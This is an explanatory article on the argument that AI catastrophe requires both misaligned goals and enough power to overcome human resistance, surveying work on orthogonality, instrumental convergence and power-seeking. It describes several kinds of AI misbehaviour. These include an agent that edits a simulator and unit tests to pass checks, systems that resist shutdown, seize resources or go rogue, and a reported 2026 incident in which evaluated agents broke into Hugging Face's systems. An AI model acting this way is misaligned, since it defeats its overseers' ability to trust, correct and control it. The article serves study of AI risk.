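# When a goal-directed AI system could cause catastrophe: misaligned goals and sufficient capability

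## The argument and its terms

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that an AI system would have to meet two conditions to cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. Its goals would have to differ from what people want, and it would have to be powerful enough to achieve them even if people tried to stop it. A system that met only one of these conditions might still do damage, but on this account it could not cause a global catastrophe by pursuing its goals.

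The worry predates the field, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Its modern form begins with *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a conference paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The paper argued that harmless-looking goals do not make a system harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract those tendencies. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom then divided the argument into two theses, one about which goals an intelligent system could have and one about what it would do to achieve them. His book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, cites the book both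 for how an AI system might gain power and for why it might then come into conflict with people.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system is goal-directed.
2. A goal-directed system causes a catastrophe by pursuing its goals only if those goals are misaligned.
3. It does so only if it also has enough power to overcome the resistance of the people who would stop it.
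4. If a goal-directed system has both misaligned goals and enough power, it will cause a catastrophe.

Premises 2 and 3 use the words "only if", so each states a necessary condition. Together with premise 1, they imply that a system lacking either condition will not cause a catastrophe in this way. Premise 4 states that the two conditions are jointly sufficient. A person can accept that the conditions are necessary without accepting that they are sufficient. For example, fire needs fuel and oxygen, but these are not enough to start one, since a woodpile in the open air has both and does not burn.

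Premise 4 is by far the bolder of the two claims, and few writers defend it without adding "probably". Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments in this area as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, rather than proven or very likely.

The four premises also do not imply that anyone will build a system that meets both conditions. An argument for that conclusion needs further premises, and Joseph Carlsmith used six in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The first three are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful goal-directed systems, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to make than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The other three are that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, that this will scale up to the disempowerment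 of all humanity, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and estimated a chance of about 5 percent that all six hold. The two-condition argument is more modest, since it concerns only what would have to be true of a system for the danger to exist.

### Definitions

A goal-directed system chooses actions because it predicts that they will bring about certain outcomes. A navigation app that compares routes by expected arrival time and picks the fastest is goal-directed in this minimal sense. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 18 degrees is not, because it follows a fixed rule and predicts nothing. A system can be goal-directed without being conscious, and Bales and colleagues point out that the argument assumes no humanlike beliefs or desires. They also report a dispute over whether advanced AI has to be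 goal-directed at all. Carlsmith thinks that goal-directed designs are so useful for complex tasks that developers will build them, or that training will produce them without developers intending it. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. If developers followed his advice, premise 1 would be false of their systems and the argument would not apply to them.

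A goal is misaligned if pursuing it leads to outcomes that the system's designers or the people affected do not want. Bales and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2016, in which developers trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. It learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely, instead of winning the race. This happened because the developers had rewarded the wrong thing, not because the system was hostile.

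Defining misalignment requires choosing whose wishes count. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. A system that carried out its developer's plan to starve a rival country would then be aligned to the developer and misaligned to everyone in that country. The definition used here counts such a system as misaligned because the people affected do not want the outcome. This makes premise 2 close to true by definition, since hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. But it also means that obedience to the developer no longer rules out misalignment.

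Capability is what a system can do when it tries, given some set of tools and permissions. A model that can find a security hole in a program when given the source code has that capability, even if its owners only use it to summarise e-mails. Capability differs from propensity, which is how likely a system is to do a harmful thing it is able to do. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, lists dangerous capabilities and misaligned goals as separate entries, and notes that people could also use the same capabilities to cause harm.

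Reach covers the tools, permissions, connections and people through which a system can affect the world. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system with access to cloud computing infrastructure may be able to create new computing resources or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to another machine, whereas a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity.

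Power is the ability to bring about outcomes against resistance. It depends on capability, reach and the strength of the opposition. A trading program with a large account could push the price of an obscure share to whatever level its strategy required, regardless of what other traders wanted, but the same program with the same account would not move the market for US government bonds. So a system's power cannot be determined by examining the system alone, and it need not come from intelligence. Bales and colleagues mention two other sources of power: large numbers of cooperating copies, and people's willingness to hand power over, as when a military gives an AI system control of its drones.

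Catastrophe means death or destruction on a global scale, or the permanent loss of human control over the future. A pandemic that killed a large share of humanity would qualify. So would an outcome in which nobody died but people could no longer overrule the systems that ran the world's armies, banks and power stations. Bales and colleagues cite the deaths of pedestrians struck by self-driving cars as a harm that AI has already caused, but these fall far below the threshold.

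### Four combinations of goals and power

A system's goals can be aligned or misaligned, and its power can be sufficient or insufficient for catastrophe, which gives four cases. Power is sufficient when the system could overcome the resistance to its causing a catastrophe.

| | Not enough power | Enough power |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned goals | A spelling checker that does what its user wants. No catastrophe. | A hypothetical system that runs a continent's electricity grid as the public wishes. It could do immense harm, but its goals give it no reason to. |
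| Misaligned goals | A chess engine. It gives human welfare no weight, and it can only move pieces. No catastrophe. | The dangerous case. Premises 2 and 3 leave catastrophe possible here; premise 4 makes it certain. |

In the grid operator example, only the system's alignment prevents the harm. If its designers misjudged its goals, nothing outside the system would prevent it.

The chess engine is safe only because it fails to meet the other condition, sufficient capability. It evaluates positions and picks the move with the best prospects of winning. Nothing in that calculation refers to people, so if its opponent's death somehow improved a position, the engine's scoring would not count the death against it. People can still run such engines on their phones without worry, because the engines can only make board moves. The engine is misaligned because its goal leaves out any concern for people,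 even though it does exactly what its makers wanted. This misalignment stays invisible as long as the engine has no options outside the game.

Omohundro added those options in his best-known illustration. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagined a chess robot that can act in the physical world and whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it and, if someone persists, to stop that person permanently. More computing power and money would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

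A blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), calls this a major mistake. A chess program searches a space of chess positions that people defined for it, and its goal has no meaning outside that space, so more computing power would never lead it to consider robbery. The post grants that a program whose possible actions extended beyond the game could well find the tactics Omohundro describes, and adds that nobody who taught chess to an armed drone should be surprised when it kills its opponent. But it regards that extension as begging the question. The post takes Omohundro to mean that even simple chess algorithms are to be feared, and it disagrees outright, because an engine confined to the game is harmless. Both sides nevertheless accept that the same goal could be deadly in a machine with a wider set of actions.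 The post is right that extra computation alone does not widen that set, but designers do widen it when they connect a system to tools.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, because the thesis treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. A superintelligent system (one far beyond human cognitive ability) might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate the decimals of pi. The thesis is the standard reply to the hope that any system clever enough to overpower humanity would also be wise enough not to want to.

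The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This skill can serve bad ends as well as good ones. The thesis does not cover "rationality" in the richer sense that some philosophers use. Bostrom illustrates the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

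David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate action would support the thesis, since no amount of knowledge would then produce good motives by itself. Bostrom does not rely on this view, because even if some beliefs do motivate, a system might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He allows a few minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

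Premises 2 and 3 do not strictly depend on the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence always brought good goals, catastrophe would still require both misalignment and power. But the two would hardly ever occur together, except where people had given a crude system enormous power, so the argument would be of little practical interest. The thesis allows for a highly intelligent system with bad goals, but it does not show how likely such a system is. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build.

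Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised an objection in 2021, which Bales and colleagues summarise. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in the sense of skill at finding means to ends. But they argue that an AI system would threaten humanity only if it had a richer general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. A system with this ability, they argue, would seek ethical coherence and might drop a monstrous goal. Both claims are open to doubt. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Nor is it obvious that a system would need to reflect on its goals to outmanoeuvre the people resisting it.

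Ben Goertzel's 2015 objection seems harder to dismiss. Human intentions, training data and training methods will constrain the goals of real systems, so the thesis could be true of possible minds and tell us little about the ones that companies actually build. This objection is fair. The thesis removes one source of reassurance, the idea that capability alone would make a system's goals good, but we need evidence about training to learn what goals real systems have.

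### The conditions in official reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, has the closest thing to an official version of the argument in its chapter on loss of control. The governments that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the series, and more than 100 experts contributed, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. According to the abstract, the independent experts had full discretion over the content, so the report has official backing but does not state any government's policy.

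The chapter names three factors that "would need to be present" for people to lose control of AI systems. The systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them in an environment that gives them the access and opportunity to cause harm. The chapter states that capability alone is not sufficient.

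The chapter's three factors are nearly equivalent to the two conditions in this account. Capability and environment together make up most of what this account calls power. The chapter also covers opposition, because its relevant capabilities include the ability to defeat other actors' attempts to regain control. Harmful propensity corresponds to misaligned goals but is slightly broader, because it also covers systems that someone has deliberately instructed to undermine control. The chapter describes the three factors as allowing a loss of control, not as guaranteeing one, so it supports premises 2 and 3 but does not address premise 4.

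The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since applied the same scheme to a real event. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all come together outside the laboratory. People halted the incident, and no catastrophe followed. The panel's broad definition of loss of control partly explains how these factors could come together without a catastrophe. It covers any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, whereas the February report reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Breaching one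 company also takes far less power than defeating everybody who would resist a catastrophe, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control.

### The use of the argument

If both conditions are necessary, removing either one blocks this route to catastrophe. Developers can work on a system's goals, which is the aim of alignment research, or they can reduce its power by limiting what it can do or access and by strengthening the people and institutions that would resist it. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that a system that robustly pursues its developers' intentions will remain controllable, but that such alignment is not necessary for control, because sufficient safety measures might also contain an unaligned system. A developer who cannot yet verify a system's goals can therefore still offer an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it could not cause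 the harm even if it tried.

By the same logic, the probability of a catastrophe by this route cannot exceed the probability that both conditions hold, which cannot exceed the smaller of their separate probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 50 percent chance of having misaligned goals and a 2 percent chance of having enough power. The risk is then at most 2 percent, even if premise 4 is true. Multiplying the two figures to get 1 percent would be a mistake, because that assumes the conditions are independent, and they may well not be. According to the claim of instrumental convergence, many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, including gaining power, so a misaligned system may be more likely than an aligned one to become powerful.

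The ceiling applies only to catastrophes that a system causes by pursuing its own goals. People could still cause a catastrophe with a powerful, perfectly obedient system.

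## How far goals must diverge to be dangerous

Premise 2 of the argument requires misaligned goals, which almost every system has because no training method reproduces people's wishes exactly. If every such error were fatal once a system had enough power, only a perfect copy of human values would be safe. Some researchers believe something close to this. Others think only extreme errors matter and that developers are unlikely to make them.

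### Degrees of misalignment

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned, because nobody wanted it to have that preference, but it would be strange to conclude that it will take over the world. Thorstad argues that misalignment leads to human disempowerment (people permanently losing the ability to decide what happens to them) only if it is much stronger than this, and he suggests two forms that stronger misalignment might take.

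In catastrophic underweighting, a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, a system values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowerment.

Suppose a system scores outcomes in points and should deduct a billion for disempowerment. If it deducted only a thousand, it would underweight disempowerment, and a small gain elsewhere could outweigh the deduction. Even a system that deducted the full billion could be subject to swamping. If it gained a point for every page it translated, and could translate two billion extra pages by seizing the world's data centres, seizing them would still increase its total score.

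Rapid swamping therefore depends on capability as well as values. A system that could never translate more than a million pages would not gain from the trade, but the same scoring rule could be dangerous in a more capable successor. Even the green tea system is safe in this respect only if the total value it places on tea has a limit. If each extra cup added the same tiny amount, enough cups would outweigh any fixed penalty.

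### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

The extreme case of underweighting is omission, where a goal gives no weight to something people value. A system that is indifferent to parks has no reason to attack them, but it may destroy them if it has another use for the land.

Suppose a town divides 10 hectares into x hectares of housing and y of parkland. The true value of a division to the residents is ln x + ln y, so an extra hectare of either kind matters less the more of it the town already has. The designers of a planning system give it a proxy, a stand-in for what the residents want, that counts only housing.

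| Housing (x) | Parkland (y) | True value (ln x + ln y) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The proxy contains the same error in every row. Moving one hectare from parkland to housing does the residents almost no harm, but a system that keeps going ruins the town by their standards. The true value falls without limit as the parkland approaches zero, and converting the last 0.99 hectares does more than a hundred times as much damage as converting the first hectare.

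If the town had started with 2 hectares of housing and 8 of parkland, the true value would have started at 2.77, and the system would have raised it until the land was evenly split. A developer who watched only this early stage would have concluded that the proxy was good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general theorem of this kind. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of them. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. Name any level of value, however low, and the theorem guarantees that the robot will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it, under the following conditions:

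- The person's true value rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it counts. Both do so continuously, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.
- The attributes draw on a shared limit, so the robot cannot keep raising one without lowering another.
- For any level of value, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
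- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to cause a loss of the size in question.

The town shows why the last two conditions matter. If the residents' true value were simply x + y, each hectare of housing would fully make up for a lost hectare of parkland. The total would stay at 10 however far the system went, and the incomplete proxy would do no harm. The compactness condition excludes cases like this, in which one good can replace another without limit. And if a law protected one hectare of parkland, the true value could never fall below 2.20, because the omitted good would have a floor. (Strictly, the theorem allows attributes to be negative, where logarithms are undefined, but the reasoning is the same.)

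Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, then levels off and drops below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

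The theorem does not establish how much optimisation it takes to do serious damage, and a very low value in the model need not mean that anybody dies. It also assumes that nobody can correct the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people can regularly replace the proxy with one that counts what matters most to them at that moment, they can guarantee steady improvement, at least until the attributes matter about equally. The guarantee requires a robot that wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and does not obstruct the corrections. Another remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, but that is hard when the designers do not know what they have omitted.

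### How small an error can be

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a smaller mistake than leaving out half of what people value. The proxy rewards the right goal but also gives a little credit for a step on the way to it. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points once, after which the system must spend 1,000 steps in an ordinary state that earns nothing. Its average is then about 0.1 points per step. If the proxy also gives 5 points per step for waiting just short of the goal, a system that maximises its average will wait there forever. It never reaches the goal, even though the mistaken credit is only a twentieth of the reward for reaching it.

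A system that waits forever is useless but not necessarily dangerous. The result is more worrying if the intermediate step is acquiring money or influence. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith treats it as a real possibility that training could lead a system to value power for its own sake rather than only as a means. He sets this aside because the traditional argument does not rely on it, and because assessing it would require a detailed account of how AI systems acquire their motivations.

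In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how accurate a goal would have to be to avoid catastrophe. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system brings them about. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective rewards few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be much safer, because it would be unlikely to get a single change accepted.

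The designers could patch this particular flaw once they noticed it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible flaws to list and exclude in advance, and they turn this into a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, a the chance that any given outcome is achievable, and v the probability of safety that the designers require. The proxy must then contain at least

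(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about what people want. The expression in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a reflects the need for alternatives: the designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy has to rank many safe ones correctly.

How alarming this bound is depends on the numbers assumed. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, one in a billion is achievable and the designers want 90 percent safety, the bound is about 5.5 billion bits, or roughly 700 megabytes. That is far more than people could supply by choosing between pairs of outcomes, since each choice provides at most one bit. Developers train language models on much more text than that, although only part of it is informative about people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for the coding agent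 because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designers would need to list perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real learners generalise, and anyone who knows that a blackout in Ohio is bad can infer that one in Ontario is bad too. The researchers respond with a version in which the system generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and they argue that the information required could still be enormous. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work. They also acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system does not explicitly optimise any objective while in use, and it is an open question whether it behaves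 as though it did.

In their paper, catastrophe means performance below a chosen safety threshold, a much lower bar than global death or destruction. Still, the paper reaches the same conclusion as the town example, that a flawed goal becomes dangerous when a system pursues it competently. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, gently optimising a well-chosen proxy does better than acting without information, even if the proxy contains very little information.

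### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) proposes an extreme version called Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that humanity would go extinct if a system pursued virtually any specified goal to the extreme. Unlike the theorem about the grid agent, it covers goals about the system's actions as well as goals about their outcomes.

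The argument begins with the difficulty of specifying what people want. Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics, so any attempt to specify them will be imperfect. A system with an imperfect goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it could take apart or modify almost anything for resources. For example, a system told to maximise the number of smiling humans might do better by its own measure if it dismantled much of the Earth to make microscopic pictures of smiling faces. People depend on their bodies and their environment, so enough disruption would kill them. The argument also assumes that restrictions on what the system may do would fail if the system were powerful enough.

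Kovarik and colleagues call this the weak version of the law because it concerns only the limit of optimisation. Any bridge will collapse under enough weight, but a driver cannot tell from this whether a particular lorry can cross. A quantitative version would have to estimate how much optimisation causes extinction and how that amount varies with the goal. The weak version could be true even if no system ever came close to that amount, so someone who thinks the risk from AI is negligible can accept it.

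Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether even the weak version is true, because they doubt that current methods could settle it. A model that could test the argument would need a world whose parts a system can dismantle and outcomes that represent human extinction. The boat-racing game in which a system learned to steer in circles has no such outcome, since a crash could at most represent the captain's death. The model must also not treat the things people care about as basic ingredients, which rules out the theorem about incomplete proxies because its variables are the things people value. Each requirement makes a model more complicated, and one that met them all might be too complex to solve. Experiments are not an easy substitute, because the informative ones might involve building increasingly powerful AI.

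They also question how much updating a system's goal over time improves safety. If developers keep training a system on human feedback, the whole process amounts to maximising human approval over the long term, which is itself an imperfect goal.

### What kind of agent would seek power

These results take for granted a system that optimises its goal thoroughly. A system can have badly mistaken values and still not be such an optimiser. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists what would have to be true of a system before the usual argument predicts rogue action, meaning an attempt to gain or keep power in ways its developers and users did not intend. Four of his prerequisites concern the system's agency:

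1. It can search for plans, choose between them according to some criteria and carry them out.
2. Planning of this kind actually drives its behaviour. A language model can write a decent business plan when asked, but it may not be choosing its words by predicting their consequences and comparing how much it prefers them.
3. It is coherent enough to finish what it starts. People often fail this test, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't.
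4. It considers plans that involve going rogue, which requires enough knowledge of the world to recognise routes to power and what power would be good for.

Two more conditions concern the system's motivations. It must care, at least a little, about what happens in the world as a result of its actions, and it must care over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it probably wouldn't have time.

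Carlsmith adds that rogue action must also be the system's best option, given the alternatives and the risk of failure. But the six prerequisites alone are enough to show that the size of an error in a system's values is a poor guide to the danger. A system that gave no weight to human life but cared only about the next ten minutes would be unlikely to attempt a takeover, while a system that planned decades ahead might have more reason to, even if the error in its values were much smaller.

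Carlsmith thinks AI agents already meet many of these prerequisites, and that developers will build systems that meet roughly all of them. A company that wants an AI system to run a business or a scientific experiment needs it to plan, act coherently and pay attention to results. He is less sure that these systems will have long time horizons, since many commercial tasks are short. But some are long, such as managing a retirement portfolio, and a long horizon could also arise by accident. For example, a system that learned to be harmless might also try to minimise harm in the distant future. Carlsmith also believes developers could get a great deal of useful work from systems that lack some of the prerequisites, so whether to build systems that meet all of them is partly the developers' choice.

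### Understanding values and acting on them

The pessimistic view is that even a system given the right instructions would probably end up with dangerously wrong goals. Barnett and Gillen (2024) defend this view in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* for systems capable of large scientific projects, such as curing cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so developers have to specify the outcome, and the system has to keep pursuing it through unforeseen obstacles. Current methods shape a system by rewarding its outward behaviour, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. Barnett and Gillen therefore expect such a system to acquire goals its developers did not intend.

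Experiments with simple agents show how this can happen. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves. In an environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined the same kind of failure on a global scale, in which a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test treatments.

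Thorstad does not think such cases support the fear of catastrophic misalignment. Russell's scenario would make sense if people had to program a goal as a bare formula, but language models understand instructions in context and recognise competing values. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it answered that it would not, and that it would aim to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. He also argues that systems become less likely to learn the wrong goal as they train on a wider range of situations. In his view, no known case of an AI system learning the wrong goal comes close to being severe enough to support the catastrophe argument.

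This is a good reply to the version of the worry in which designers leave something out of a system's goal. The planning system in the town example ruins the parks because its goal does not mention them, and a language model could supply what the designers forgot. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, a system can understand a value without being motivated by it, much as a fraudster can know what honesty requires. GPT-4o's answer is strong evidence that it could recognise the objection to Russell's plan, but much weaker evidence about what would guide its actions if it could carry the plan out. Thorstad grants that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans, so a well-motivated system and a badly motivated one with equal understanding might give the same answer.

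The pessimistic argument also has a gap. Many goals may fit a system's behaviour in training, but that does not mean training is equally likely to produce each of them. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, yet a statistician's software reliably picks a smooth one. Developers would need to know which goals training favours, and they cannot learn this by counting the possible goals. Barnett and Gillen say they are fairly confident in most of their individual claims but expect parts of their report to contain mistakes, possibly serious enough to change its conclusions.

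Recent evidence about trained systems supports part of each view. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini for reports that AI agents have modified unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a program works, to improve their benchmark scores. These agents are much more sophisticated than the one with the bucket, so broad training has not eliminated this kind of failure. But the behaviour does not show what goal, if any, lay behind it. An agent might value high scores for their own sake, or it might have picked up a habit that is useful only in programming tasks. A system that cheats on tests could also still give proper weight to how bad human disempowerment would be.

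## Why divergent goals would lead to conflict with people

A system can have the wrong goals without coming into conflict with anyone, just as two sisters, one who collects stamps and one who collects coins, may never quarrel unless they both need the same cupboard. The argument that a misaligned system would end up opposing people is based on what it needs to achieve its goal. Whatever that goal is, people control things that affect whether it succeeds. They own the land, energy and computers it could use, and they can switch it off or retrain it to pursue something else.

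Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a system that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The system might turn the whole planet, including everyone on it, into computers to help find a proof.

This is an example of instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists intermediate goals that would be useful for many different final goals, including survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Later writers, including Carlsmith, added power, which arguably covers most of the others. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, a rational system need not resist retraining, although it could still have reasons to resist being switched off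 or to take what people own.

### When an indifferent system takes what people have

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine when a system that doesn't care about people would ignore them. The model's universe is divided into regions, and an agent chooses an action in each region at every step. Some actions require resources, such as energy or machinery, and some produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score. People live in one region, and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that the region gets the same score whatever happens there.

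Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from the human region if two conditions hold:

- Taking the resources pays for itself. The agent may have to invest something first, but it gets at least as much back, as when solar panels repay the energy that went into making them. The investment must also not use up anything the agent needs elsewhere at the time.
- The extra resources make possible a plan for the other regions that scores higher than anything the agent could do there without them.

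The result also covers an agent that cares about the human region to a limited extent. If nothing that happens there can change the agent's score by more than 10 points, and the region's resources would earn it an extra 15 points elsewhere, then every optimal plan still involves taking those resources.

The paper's example is a toy world in which each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible outside the human region to be 1. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. If the human region and the rest of the world each have four bits, all set to 0, an agent that leaves the human region alone can get at most two 1s, by burning two outside bits to flip the other two. If it burns the four human bits instead, it can flip all four outside bits to 1.

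Making the agent care about the human region does not necessarily help. If it also wants 1s there, it will set some of the human bits to 1 and burn nearly all the rest. People who valued a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it whether or not the agent cared about their region.

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that powerful systems would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could mine the asteroids and strip the Earth as well. Abundance elsewhere would protect people only if an agent would use more resources in stripping the Earth than it would gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible because people already extract a surplus from the biosphere easily.

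The theorem is weaker than the toy example suggests. It guarantees only that the agent takes something from the human region, which might be as little as a few trees. The agent in the example takes almost everything because nearly every bit is useful to it and nobody resists. Resistance would force the agent to spend more resources on taking things, and if people could resist strongly enough, the first condition would fail. The model therefore predicts that an agent will seize resources only if it is already powerful enough to gain by doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a weaker agent to trade with people for as long as it gains more from trade than from force. They also acknowledge that no real system could always find the optimal plan, and that their model represents the agent's own destruction only crudely.

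### Why most goals favour staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals with shutdown more directly. A small example shows the idea behind its theorem. A system must choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets the system choose between B, C and D. Nobody knows what the system wants, so each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The favourite is therefore behind the second door three times in four. If outcome A is being switched off, three-quarters of possible favourites give the system a reason to stay on. With 99 alternatives to being switched off, the share would be 99 percent.

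The theorem extends this reasoning to environments with many states and many steps. A reward function gives each state a number, and swapping these numbers between states produces other reward functions, called permutations. Suppose one action opens up all the possibilities that another does, once the states are relabelled, and some further useful ones. Then for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second, and for some reward functions strictly more do. The theorem requires that the system cannot reach the same states by another route.

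Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from it:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The symbol E means an average over the possible reward functions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The fraction at the front converts a total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the system stays forever in the outcome it picks, its power is 1/2 behind the first door and 3/4 behind the second. (The expected value of the best of n such numbers is n/(n + 1).)

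Designers often represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, so agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour not walking straight into a ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

The theorem falls far short of proving that AI systems will fight people. It applies only to perfect decision-makers in finite environments. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power disempowers other agents. They also count every permutation of a reward function equally, although developers do not choose reward functions at random.

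### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims, each stronger than the last. Applied to power, they are:

1. **Goal Realization:** Power would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
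3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of the evidence supports the first. Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample to inferring the third from the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent can therefore find something very useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

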